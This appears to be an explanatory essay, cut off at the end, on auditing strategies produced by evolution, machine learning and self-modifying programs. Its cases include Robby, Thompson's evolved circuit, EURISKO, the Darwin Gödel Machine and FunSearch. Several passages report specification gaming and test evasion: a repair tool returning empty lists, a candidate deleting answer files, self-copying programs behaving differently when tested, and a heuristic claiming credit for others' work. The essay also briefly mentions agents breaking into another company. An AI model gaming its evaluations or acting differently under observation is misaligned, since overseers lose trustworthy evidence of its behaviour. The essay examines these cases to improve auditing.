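# Auditing decision strategies that were evolved or learned, and the limits of spot tests

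## What an audit of a machine's strategy asks

People write most software by deciding, line by line, what it should do. Some programs come from a search instead. People choose a way to generate candidate programs and a way to score them, and a computer tries candidates until one scores well. Evolutionary algorithms and machine learning both work roughly like this. Nobody involved knew why the resulting program decides as it does, so whoever checks it has no written reasons to read and can't get them by asking the author.

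In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagine a bank that uses machine learning to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible because the program is not given applicants' race. Yet the approval rate for Black applicants keeps dropping, and in a test of ten real applicants whom a separate panel judged equally qualified, the program accepts the white applicants and rejects the Black ones. If the program is a decision tree (a branching series of questions that ends in a verdict), an auditor may find the branch responsible, which uses the addresses of applicants who were born in or used to live in mostly poor areas. If the program is a complicated neural network or the product of simulated evolution, finding the reason may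 be nearly impossible.

In July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, over allegations that included harm to Black and Hispanic applicants from its AI models. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, one model used the average rate of loan defaults associated with particular colleges. Hudson Cook, another law firm, says the office objected less to the use of this public figure than to Earnest's alleged failure to test how it affected different groups. Investigators could identify the suspect variable because it was a named input with a weight attached. The bank's auditor may have a harder task, with no such input to identify.

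The bank's program holds a strategy. A strategy is a rule, in any form, that determines what a system does in each situation it may meet. A written lending policy is a strategy, and so is a file of ten million numbers used to turn an application into a yes or a no. The evaluator is the procedure that scores candidate strategies during the search, for instance by counting how many past borrowers each one would have correctly classified as repaying or defaulting. The search selects a strategy only by this score, so if an old address helps to predict default, a candidate that uses it beats one that doesn't, even if the bank's lawyers would have objected.

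An audit is meant to establish whether a strategy does what it should, for acceptable reasons, including in cases not yet seen. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, define auditing more loosely, as the systematic evaluation of a system, often against criteria fixed in advance. The extra requirements matter because of how evolved and learned strategies are produced. A loan officer who made good decisions last year for sensible reasons will probably make good ones next year. A program found by a search may have made the same decisions by exploiting a quirk of last year's data, so its record is weaker evidence about the future.

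Checking the ten applicants is a spot test, in which the auditor examines a small number of decisions and infers from them how the system behaves elsewhere. The auditor's next obstacle is opacity, which means that a person with access to a strategy still cannot predict or explain its decisions. Opacity is different from secrecy, because the network would be just as opaque if the bank handed over every file it has.

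### How a program comes to hold a strategy

When a programmer writes "refuse anyone whose debt payments exceed 40 percent of income", they have a reason before they write the code. An auditor can read the rule, ask for the memo behind it and disagree with both. But hand-written programs aren't always predictable. Bostrom and Yudkowsky cite Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not foresee its reply to a particular attack, because they had written a procedure for working out moves, not a list of moves. They could justifiably believe that its moves would tend to lead towards won positions.

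An evolutionary algorithm begins with a population of candidate strategies, each encoded as a string of symbols. *An introduction to genetic algorithms for neural networks* describes a version in which the computer ranks the candidates by score, picks pairs with a preference for high scorers, and creates new candidates by splicing two parents together (crossover) and making random changes (mutation). It may also keep the best performers from the previous generation. Then it repeats the cycle. The process doesn't depend on what the strings mean, so it could be used for lending rules or aircraft wings. A person writes the encoding and the evaluator, but the strategies themselves come from repeated variation and selection, and often contain a good deal of useless code.

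A self-modifying program changes the rules by which it decides or searches. Suppose the bank's programmers write a first version that, each month, proposes an edit to its own code, runs the edited copy on recent loans and keeps the edit if the copy does better. After two years, the strategy in use may share little with the one the programmers wrote, although every change followed a written procedure. If the program can also edit the code that proposes or judges edits, the evaluator can change too. An audit of such a program describes one version of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for AI systems generally. It warns that conclusions that were accurate at the time of an assessment can mislead within days or weeks, and recommends that findings state the conditions under which they are valid and lapse when those conditions fail.

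A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Gradient descent sets them. The computer feeds in a past application, compares the network's output with what the borrower really did, and expresses the error as a single number, the loss $L$. Calculus then gives, for every weight $w$, the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss, and the computer shifts each weight a little that way:

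$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Repeated over enough examples, this can produce a very good predictor. The loss is the evaluator here, and the strategy is spread over all the weights together, which is why reading them one at a time explains so little. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, acquire their strategies in the same basic way, starting with the task of predicting the next piece of a text.

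### An old worry, and how far it goes

Complaints about opacity predate the present systems. Michie (1985) objected to a chess program by Ken Thompson that looked up its answers in a huge precomputed table. He called the result "inscrutable to human users"; anyone could have read any entry in the table, but reading it would not have helped. In 1996 Blay Whitby applied the same word to networks and evolved programs. He wrote that with such software "we can know that it works and test it over a number of cases", but typically we will never know exactly how it works, which leaves us with spot tests.

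In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser quoted Whitby in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Muehlhauser summarised what he took to be a common view, that testing from outside gives some confidence in any system and that people can check a system further if they can inspect it, but that unfortunately many of the most useful methods are among the hardest to inspect. He put hand-coded logic towards the transparent end of a spectrum, and neural networks and complex evolved solutions towards the opaque end.

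Muehlhauser then qualified this in ways that have held up well. He noted that transparency depends on size. A set of 200 logical rules may be easier to follow than a 200-node Bayesian network (a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them), but it is unclear which is easier to follow at 100,000 of each. A Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept may be no clearer than a large neural network. This weakens the contrast that Bostrom and Yudkowsky draw, since they count Bayesian networks among the transparent methods. Muehlhauser also asked how much of a system's transparency depends on the system itself and how much on the quality of the interface used to inspect it. If much of it depends on the interface, then opacity is partly due to the inspector's tools, and Whitby's "never" was partly a prediction about future tools.

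### How often, where and why

The bank's auditor could be trying to find out how often the program treats applicants wrongly, in which cases it does so, or why it decides as it does. People confuse these questions, and an answer to one can be nearly useless for answering another.

How often is a question about averages over outputs. It takes a large sample of cases that resembles the real flow of applications, plus some standard for what counts as wrong. The ten applicants can't supply a rate, since someone picked them to make a comparison. One common measure is the gap between the average decisions for two groups,

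$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid A=1]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid A=0]\,\bigr|$$

where $f(x)$ is the program's decision on application $x$ and $A$ marks the group. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers and then trained other networks, as stand-ins for auditors, to estimate this gap. For reasonably large auditing networks, going from a handful of queries to 100 cut the average error of the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10. Letting the auditor see inside the classifier cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, as the outputs already contain everything that defines the gap.

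Finding where a strategy fails is harder, because the failures may occur only on rare inputs that no reasonable sample includes. A commenter in the online discussion of Muehlhauser's survey, *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, gave the example of quicksort, a standard method for putting a list in order. On random lists of $n$ items its running time grows like $n\log n$, and a thousand random tests will confirm this. On rare orderings it grows like $n^2$. For a million items that is roughly the difference between 20 million steps and a trillion, and an attacker who has studied the code can construct such a list. Another commenter objected that serious testers don't rely on random inputs and would soon find the problem. They probably would, because people understand quicksort and know which lists to try. Nobody has that knowledge of an evolved lending program, so the auditor needs some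 method of searching for its failures.

To learn why a program made a decision, the auditor needs evidence about the process behind it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest that an applicant might lose out because of a first name that the program associates with people who don't pay. Ten rejections would look the same whether the cause was the name or the address, though the remedies differ. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives a parallel case, in which an auditor suspects that a language model adapts its answers to a user's politics. Examples of even-handed answers are weak evidence that it doesn't. If a classifier can't tell from the model's internal activity whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence, though only as strong as the classifier.

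Goyal and colleagues also measured two tasks closer to this kind of question. In one, auditors had to notice when a developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.50, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, regardless of how many queries they had or how large a network. Seeing the raw score and all the hidden layers (the network's intermediate calculations) improved this result by about 0.19 on average. In the other task, auditors had to detect lies by four language models. They did better on average with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer (0.92) than with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers (0.90). I wouldn't put much weight on the exact sizes of these differences.

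The classifiers in the first task had only five inputs, and the lie detectors' scores fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. But the ordering fits the questions, because testing more cases helps show how often a strategy does something, and seeing its process helps explain why.

Knowing why a strategy makes its decisions doesn't answer the audit's other questions. An auditor who finds the branch in a decision tree that tests an applicant's address knows the mechanism, but still has to count how many applicants it rejected.

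### What the auditor can get hold of

Which of these questions an auditor can answer depends heavily on access. The main kinds are these:

- Outputs only, or black-box access. The auditor chooses inputs and observes what comes back. Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of such queries can reveal failures but, without further assumptions, can't guarantee that there are none.
- The code or weights, or white-box access. The auditor can read the program, trace its calculations and use gradients to steer an input towards a failure. Partial versions, such as seeing the probabilities behind an answer, go by the name of grey-box access.
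- The training record: the data, the evaluator, the settings, the developer's own test results. Casper and colleagues call this outside-the-box access.

Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to inspecting every component as well. They argue that auditors need at least black-box access, because it yields evidence about the model actually in use. The training record alone can't provide this, since the same data and procedure can produce models that behave quite differently. But the record can reveal a bad evaluator. Cen and Alur recount that around 2017, one of Facebook's formulas for ranking posts gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's own data scientists later found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Someone who read the formula early on might have asked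 whether it would promote such posts.

Casper and colleagues want much more than Cen and Alur's minimum, but the two papers mostly address different questions. Cen and Alur concede that black-box audits can't reveal developers' intentions or practices, but their minimum may well be enough to measure a gap in approval rates.

The most independent investigators tend to have the least access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) gives the model's owner as the typical white-box investigator and an external regulator as the typical black-box one. When the evaluation group METR (2026) assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could query the final model and a "railfree" version, read the raw reasoning text and see the company's answers to a questionnaire. But OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

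In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The programme that followed in November covers four organisations. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports critics' complaints that the scopes are narrow and that none of the four can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that it expects to deepen these arrangements, for which no standards exist yet. Apollo Research, one of the four, had already argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the finished model isn't enough, though it has an interest in being given access. It said such tests could not have caught that summer's break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

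## Find out how the strategy was made

Apollo's complaint that tests of a finished system miss problems that began earlier also applies to systems far simpler than OpenAI's. Before testing anything, the bank's auditor can ask what the search could vary, what the evaluator measured, what conditions the candidates faced during evaluation, and whether the program is still changing. The answers won't show how the program decides, but they often suggest where it will fail. Some of the clearest evidence for this comes from evolved strategies small enough to print on half a page.

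### A robot that leaves cans behind

Robby is a simulated robot that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell invented to show how genetic algorithms work. These algorithms evolve strings by splicing and mutating them. Robby moves around a 10-by-10 grid scattered with soda cans and has 200 turns to collect as many as possible. It has no memory and sees only its own square and the four next to it. Each of those five squares is empty, holds a can or is a wall, which gives $3^5 = 243$ situations. A strategy is a string of 243 digits, one per situation, so anyone can look up what Robby does in any of them. Each digit stands for one of seven actions: a step north, south, east or west, a step in a random direction, picking up a can, or doing nothing.

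In *Understanding non-modular functionality*, the philosophers Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen reran Mitchell's experiment. A string's score was roughly the number of cans it collected, averaged over several trials. After about 800 generations, the best strings were beating a sensible strategy written by a person, and the final score was about 480 points to 420.

Some entries in the winning strings look like mistakes, such as those that make Robby walk away from a can it is standing on. Suppose there is a can under Robby, another to the west and another to the east. If Robby picks up the middle can and then goes west, the eastern can is two squares away, out of sight, and Robby has no way to remember it. If Robby leaves the middle can as a marker and goes west first, it can see the middle can from there, step back to it, and then see the eastern one. An auditor who looked only at this entry would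 probably call it an error, but "correcting" it would probably lower Robby's score.

When Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen placed a few extra walls on the grid at random, the strategy's average score collapsed. They attribute this to how closely Robby's methods fit its surroundings. For example, when most of the cans are gone, Robby travels around the edge of the grid, heads inwards when it detects a can, and then goes straight back to the south wall.

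Robby was bred on a bare grid, where it can't be inside a wall or have walls to both north and south, or to both east and west. That leaves $2 \times 8 \times 8 = 128$ situations that can occur. The digits for the other 115 situations never affected any score, so they are whatever crossover and mutation left there. With walls inside the grid, up to 34 of those 115 situations can occur. An auditor who knew only the layout of the training grid could have listed all 34 before running a test.

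Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen ask why a person can read every digit and still not understand the strategy. They treat understanding as the ability to correctly answer what-if questions, such as what would happen to the score if this digit were a 3. A person can answer such questions only if the effects of a small change stay local, or at least spread in a way the person can follow. This requires modularity, which means that the system has parts whose contributions people can understand and change separately. If every small change has intractable effects elsewhere, no model that fits in a finite mind will give the right answers, and they argue that understanding is then impossible.

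People usually make sense of a complicated thing by splitting its behaviour into simpler jobs, splitting the thing into parts, and matching the jobs to the parts. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen give three reasons why this fails for Robby:

- No part of the string is reserved for a particular job. The marker trick and the wall-following are each spread over many digits, and both can use the same ones. There is almost nothing between the single move and the whole strategy, which they call a flat hierarchy.
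- The jobs interact strongly. A change to the marker trick also alters how well the wall-following works, so it is next to impossible to predict what a partial change will do to the score.
- The value of a digit depends on the surroundings and on the other digits. Nobody would even notice the marker trick on a grid without suitable clusters of cans.

I think this is right about a person with a printout, but a person with a laptop can do much better. Each digit has six alternatives, which makes 1,458 single edits, and a computer can measure how each one changes the score. It can also feasibly test every pair of edits, of which there are about a million. There are about half a billion triples. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen accept this approach, since they allow the one who understands to be a person and a computer together. However, the results only hold for the kind of grid simulated, so someone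 has to think of inner walls before a simulation can show their effect. The method also scales badly. A lending network with ten million weights has about 50 trillion pairs of weights, even before anyone decides how much to change each one.

### A circuit that depended on its chip

Robby's moves have fixed meanings, whereas the circuits evolved in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) could use any property of the silicon that helped. A genetic algorithm produced them on a physical chip called a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections software can set. Thompson used 100 of the cells and specified each design with 1,800 bits. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had no clock, and each cell reacts within a few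 nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every 1 and 0.1 milliseconds. The circuit therefore had to measure intervals tens of thousands of times longer than its cells' reaction times. Thompson reports that many people thought this would be impossible.

To score a design, the computer loaded it onto the chip and played ten half-second bursts in random order, five of each tone. A separate device added up the output voltage over each burst $t$ to give a reading $i_t$. The score was

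$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t - k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|$$

where $S_1$ is the set of 1 kHz bursts and $S_{10}$ the set of 10 kHz bursts. A design scores well if its average output differs a lot between the tones. Thompson chose the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ so that a circuit which merely copied its input to its output would get zero. With both constants set to 1, small measurement effects gave these useless circuits some credit, and the search could not get past them. Nothing in the formula concerns temperature, or whether the design would work on any other chip.

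After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, the best circuit looked perfect on an oscilloscope. Thompson then looked for cells that he could hold at a constant value without affecting the circuit's behaviour, and found that only 32 of the 100 mattered. A few of the 32 had no connected path to the output, but holding them constant still made the circuit worse, in one case severely. Thompson suspected that they were affecting their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

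The circuit worked over the range of about 10°C the laboratory had gone through during the run. It began to misbehave at 43°C, when Thompson heated it with a light bulb, and at 23.5°C, with the windows open on a cool evening. When he moved the final population to another corner of the same chip, the previously best design lost about 7 percent of its score. Another design in the population was within 0.1 percent of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect behaviour. These results fit how the circuit was made, since every candidate had been scored in one corner of one chip in one room. As a remedy, Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, though he warned that this might not work.

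Thompson and Paul Layzell later explained much of how the circuit works. While the input is high, the circuit is idle. Its main feedback loops settle within 20 nanoseconds, and the input stays high for 500 microseconds with the low tone and 50 with the high one. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input dropping, the output is correct for that pulse's length. They found that the pulse's length alters how a brief oscillation starts in one part of the circuit, and that two other parts turn this difference into a steady output. The unconnected cells lie along the path of these signals and seem to adjust the timing.

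One of their methods was to examine the circuit's ancestors. The first design in the run that responded to frequency did so crudely, by oscillating at one of two rates after each pulse. This revealed the mechanism that later generations had refined. An auditor who receives only the final design can't examine its ancestors.

They never found out how the chip keeps track of the pulse length while nothing in it is switching. They guessed that charge slowly builds up somewhere in the silicon. Neither simulations nor a copy of the circuit built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour. The most practical worry was that a circuit tested for only seconds at a time might go wrong after hours or days. They concluded that such faults were highly unlikely, since every high half-cycle forces the whole circuit back into the same logical state. They reached this conclusion without fully explaining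 how the circuit works, and auditors will often have to settle for a partial explanation too.

### Parts that do nothing

Having 68 idle cells out of 100 isn't unusual for an evolved design. In genetic programming, where the candidates are programs that can change in length, idle parts tend to pile up, and practitioners call this bloat. Suppose an evolved lending rule contains

$$\text{income} + 0 \times (\ldots)$$

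Whatever is inside the brackets can't affect a decision, so the evaluator neither rewards nor penalises it. A common explanation for why such code grows is that crossover and mutation usually damage working code. If most of a program is idle, a random change will probably land somewhere harmless, so the program's offspring are more likely to keep its score. Thompson mentions a similar tendency for circuits to evolve so that mutations hardly affect them. His designs had a fixed length and couldn't grow, and he suggested that the same pressure might have shrunk the working core instead.

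Because of bloat, the length of an evolved program is a poor guide to how complicated its strategy is. It makes sense for an auditor to remove the idle parts before reading the program, but they have to be careful about what counts as idle. The bracket above is harmless on every possible input. Robby's 115 unused digits also had no effect on the score, but some of them came into use once walls were added. Thompson had difficulty identifying idle cells too. Some cells had so little influence that holding any one of them constant made no detectable difference, but holding all of them constant caused a noticeable loss. He had to watch the oscilloscope for minutes at a time to tell these cells from the idle ones.

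### What the evaluator rewarded

The evaluator can also reward something that nobody wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories of this from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms.

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it, and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order. In other experiments, the evaluator compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted those files. With them missing, the evaluator gave full marks to that candidate and all its peers, so many perfect scores suddenly appeared although the programs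 were still plainly broken. An auditor who had read the sorting tests could have predicted the empty list. The deleted files would have been harder to foresee, but the jump in scores is visible in a log of the run.

I find Charles Ofria's story more worrying for auditors. Ofria was studying how small self-copying programs evolve to withstand mutations, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. So he ran each new mutant in a separate test environment and eliminated it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some mutants stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs. They therefore passed the test, then copied themselves faster than their parents everywhere else.

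Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one, which helped but didn't stop the rise. Programs now performed the tasks that sped them up only some of the time, so a program that did a task half of the time had an even chance of passing the test. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the normal environment and removing any program that would have outpaced its ancestors. Programs could pass the earlier tests without any deception, because those tests removed only the mutants whose extra speed showed up during testing.

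Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes out of 90 submissions because they were surprising, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often this happens, though they think the most common surprise in the field is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they did select. There is also a bias toward undercounting, because people noticed these cases by their odd results and would have missed an evolved strategy that exploited its evaluator without looking odd.

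### Designs that come apart

Evolved strategies don't have to be opaque. Robby's task stayed the same from the first generation to the last. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon, whose work Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen discuss, instead evolved designs for goals that kept changing, each a different combination of the same sub-goals, and the designs came out modular. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen attribute this to what selection favours. When the task never changes, it favours strategies that depend on every detail of the task, but when the sub-goals change one at a time, it helps to be able to adjust one part without disturbing the rest. Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson also obtained modular networks, by penalising candidates that used more connections.

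*Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues, 2024) points out that genetic programming has long produced readable formulas and rules. A developer can also encourage readability directly by restricting the search to components that people understand, rewarding compactness, or having the search treat accuracy and simplicity as separate goals and then choosing from the trade-offs it finds. Some evolved rules for packing items into bins are short enough to read in a minute. A short evolved rule like this can be easier to audit than a large program that people wrote.

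Zhou and colleagues note, however, that some problems need a complex model, and a simple one will do badly on them. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen also see no reason to expect an evolved division of labour to match the one a programmer would choose, so a person may not recognise what the modular parts do. Still, the auditor can ask the bank whether anything in its search favoured short or separable designs. If nothing did, the auditor should expect a strategy more like Robby's.

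### A program that edited its own rules of thumb

Robby and the circuit stopped changing when their searches ended. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford in the late 1970s and early 1980s, could change its own search rules.

Eurisko grew out of Lenat's earlier program AM (Automated Mathematician). AM began with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "if a concept has few examples, try a more general version of it". By applying the heuristics to the concepts, it reached arithmetic and prime numbers. According to Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, AM began to falter after about 200 discoveries, and the share of good ones fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, attribute this to AM's apparent inability to discover new heuristics for the fields it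 had opened up.

In EURISKO, Lenat stored heuristics in the same format as every other concept, as records with named slots. One slot held the concept's worth, on a scale up to 1,000, and another named its creator, which was either Lenat or the heuristic that had produced it. Because heuristics acted on records and were now records themselves, they could act on one another. For example, heuristics about when to generalise a concept, or when to lower its worth, could also be applied to heuristics.

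Lenat's best-known use of EURISKO was in Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits. He gave the program 146 concepts from the game and left it to simulate battles at night. Energy guns started with a worth of 500, which dropped to 100 after many battles in which armour easily stopped them. Most entrants in the 1981 national tournament brought about twenty agile, lightly armoured ships with one enormous gun each. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In the first battle it lost 50 ships, and its opponent lost 19 of its 20. Lenat won the tournament and won again in 1982 under changed rules. He withdrew after the organisers said another win would end the tournaments.

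Lenat also noticed a heuristic whose worth kept rising although it did nothing useful. It found the new concepts with the highest worth and wrote its own name into their creator slots, so the evaluator credited it with other heuristics' discoveries. As with the deleted answer files, a candidate could write to records that the evaluator relied on. But in EURISKO this was part of the design, because the program kept score in the same records it was supposed to improve.

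Nearly all of this rests on Lenat's own account, as Johnson interviewed him and drew on his papers. Lenat wrote that the credit for the Traveller win should be split about 60/40 between himself and the program, because he had weeded out errors and recognised some of the good ideas. Johnson reports that a personal computer ran about 10,000 battles of two to thirty minutes each over a period of weeks. Running continuously, it would have needed two weeks at two minutes per battle and about seven months at thirty, so most of the battles must have been short.

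For decades nobody could check, because Lenat kept the source code private and later said he had no copy. In late 2023, after his death, a programmer who goes by White_Flame found Lenat's old files in a public archive of Stanford's computers. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes the code as dense and often uncommented, and reports that another enthusiast then got EURISKO running "with almost no changes". The archive also contains *Overview of EURISKO*, by Lenat's colleague Greiner (1981), which confirms that the system was meant to generate new heuristics and use them.

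EURISKO existed, it runs, and people can now read it. White_Flame doesn't report that anyone has regenerated the Traveller fleets. Without that, it's hard to tell how much of the winning design came from the program and how much from Lenat, who spent mornings editing its results. An auditor of a self-modifying program has the same problem whenever people have intervened without keeping a record.

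### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite increased its expected utility. This would make auditing much easier, because every edit would come with a proof that auditors could check. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes, so the system they describe in *Darwin Gödel Machine* tests its edits instead.

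It starts with one coding agent, which is a program that uses a language model to write and run code. The language model stays fixed, and only the code around it changes. Each of the 80 rounds goes like this:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent goes through the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and writes that feature into its own code. This makes a new agent.
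3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to 50 more. In the main experiment, an agent that solved over 40 percent of these 60 tasks and ranked in the top two then faced another 140.
4. Any agent that can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The last rule mattered because two of the edits in the best agent's ancestry had reduced performance when they were made. The share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, rose from 20 to 50 percent. Most of the changes were ones a competent engineer might have tried, such as viewing files by line, making several attempts at a task, and using another model to choose the best attempt.

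The second experiment, on a benchmark called Polyglot, gives some idea of how far to trust such scores. The score rose from 14 to 38 percent on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The starting agent did about equally well on both, but the search tasks overstated the winning agent's score by about seven points. A gap of roughly this size is expected, because a score based on 50 tasks has a standard error of about seven points at this level, and choosing the best of many agents favours those that scored well by chance. Most of the gain was real, however. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, which had played no part in its selection.

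Zhang and colleagues kept every archived version along with the changes that led to it, so an auditor could trace the final agent back edit by edit. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and found no evidence of harmful behaviour. The agents couldn't change the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents, so an auditor could examine those rules once and rely on them for the whole run. An auditor could also ask whether the agents were able to edit the tests. The paper's ethics statement gives the scope of self-improvement as the agent's own code "and evaluation harnesses", and it isn't clear whether that includes editing the tests or only running inside them.

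Later systems have changed parts of this arrangement. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two of them. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the performance of an agent's whole line of descent, so an agent can be valuable for what its descendants do. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a problem, so an auditor can't assume that the program tested is the one that will handle later tasks. Gödel Agent (2024), which predates the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the newer Hyperagents go further. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), they also make the procedure for modifying the program editable. An auditor of these systems therefore has fewer fixed parts to rely on than an auditor of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

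### What one audit covers

An auditor who wants to be 95 percent confident that a program fails on fewer than 1 in 100 cases needs about 300 tests without a failure. If the program then edits itself, those results apply only to the earlier version. Testing 80 revisions to the same standard takes $80 \times 300 = 24{,}000$ tests. The most promising agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine's main experiment got 200 tests each.

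Not every revision needs an audit. Most of the 80 agents were never going to be used, and a developer can stop the search, pick one version and submit that. But if a program keeps changing while in use, each revision needs an audit. If the bank's program edits itself once a month, it will go through 80 revisions in less than seven years, and each version will make decisions about real applicants.

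Even 24,000 tests, 300 for each of 80 versions, could miss some faulty versions. A version that fails on 1 percent of cases has about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 tests in a row ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$). If all 80 versions failed at that rate, about four would pass every test.

An auditor can save money by auditing only the edit and reusing the old results for everything it doesn't touch, to the extent that the program is modular. If an edit changes only how an agent displays files, and the display code is separate from the rest, most of the earlier tests probably still apply. For a program like Robby, where one digit can alter the value of many others, the auditor has to start again. A bank that chose a non-modular design because it scored slightly better would have to pay for a full audit at every revision.

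Reusing the same 300 cases each time saves the auditor the work of writing new ones. But if the results help decide which edits survive, the cases become part of the evaluator, and the program will gradually be selected to pass them, much as Ofria's programs were.

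## Read the strategy

An auditor with white-box access can read the current version of a program, even one that edits itself every month. This achieves little for a network of ten million weights. Many searches produce ordinary source code, which people can read, but a study of evolved packing rules shows how little of such code they may understand.

### A packing rule that makes sense

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin before the next arrives. All bins have the same capacity, and the aim is to use as few as possible. BestFit, a standard rule, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. FirstFit uses the earliest bin with room, and WorstFit uses the emptiest bin already in use.

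In December 2023, Romera-Paredes and colleagues introduced FunSearch in *Nature*. FunSearch is an evolutionary algorithm in which a language model reads some of the best programs so far and writes a new one, which an evaluator scores on sample problems. For bin packing, FunSearch evolved only the function that scores each bin, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score. Its creators claimed that "FunSearch outputs programs that tend to be interpretable". Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, analyzed the evolved rules to test this claim.

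One of the rules, c12, is for bins of 150 units and items between 20 and 100 units, with all sizes equally likely. It scores each bin only by the gap, the space that would remain after the item went in. A gap of up to 2 scores 4, up to 3 scores 3, up to 5 scores 2, and up to 7 scores 1. Gaps from 8 to 21 score between 0.9 and 0.98. Any larger gap scores 0.99.

Suppose an item of 50 arrives and there are three bins to choose from:

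| Free space in the bin | Gap after the item goes in | c12's score |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 5 | 2 |
| 65 | 15 | 0.97 |
| 150 (empty) | 100 | 0.99 |

c12 puts the item into the bin with 55 units free, as BestFit would. Without that bin, BestFit would use the one with 65 units free, but c12 opens the empty bin, because 0.99 is higher than 0.97. This looks wasteful until one remembers that no item is smaller than 20. Nothing could ever go into a gap of 15, so those 15 units would be lost for good. If c12 leaves the bin alone, an item of between 58 and 65 may arrive later and fill it almost completely.

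The differences between the scores from 0.9 to 0.98 never matter, because an empty bin with a score of 0.99 is always available. As a result, c12 never chooses a bin where the gap would be between 8 and 21. Herrmann and Pallez point out that five of the code's eleven branches could be removed. If the empty bins ran out, these scores would start to determine where items went, much as Robby's unused digits came into use once there were inner walls.

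FunSearch evolved c12 on sequences of 120 items. Over 1,000 sequences of 500 items, c12 used on average 2.0 percent fewer bins than BestFit. With fewer than about 90 items it did worse than BestFit, presumably because too few items arrived to fill the bins it had kept open. The code doesn't refer to the number of items, so a reader would have to think of this weakness independently.

Herrmann and Pallez checked their reading of c12 by writing it as a simpler rule that uses BestFit where the gap would be less than 7, and otherwise uses FirstFit among bins where the gap would be more than 21. This rule matched c12 closely enough to replace it, using exactly as many bins on 68.8 percent of the sequences and differing by less than two bins on all the others.

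### A shorter rule that doesn't

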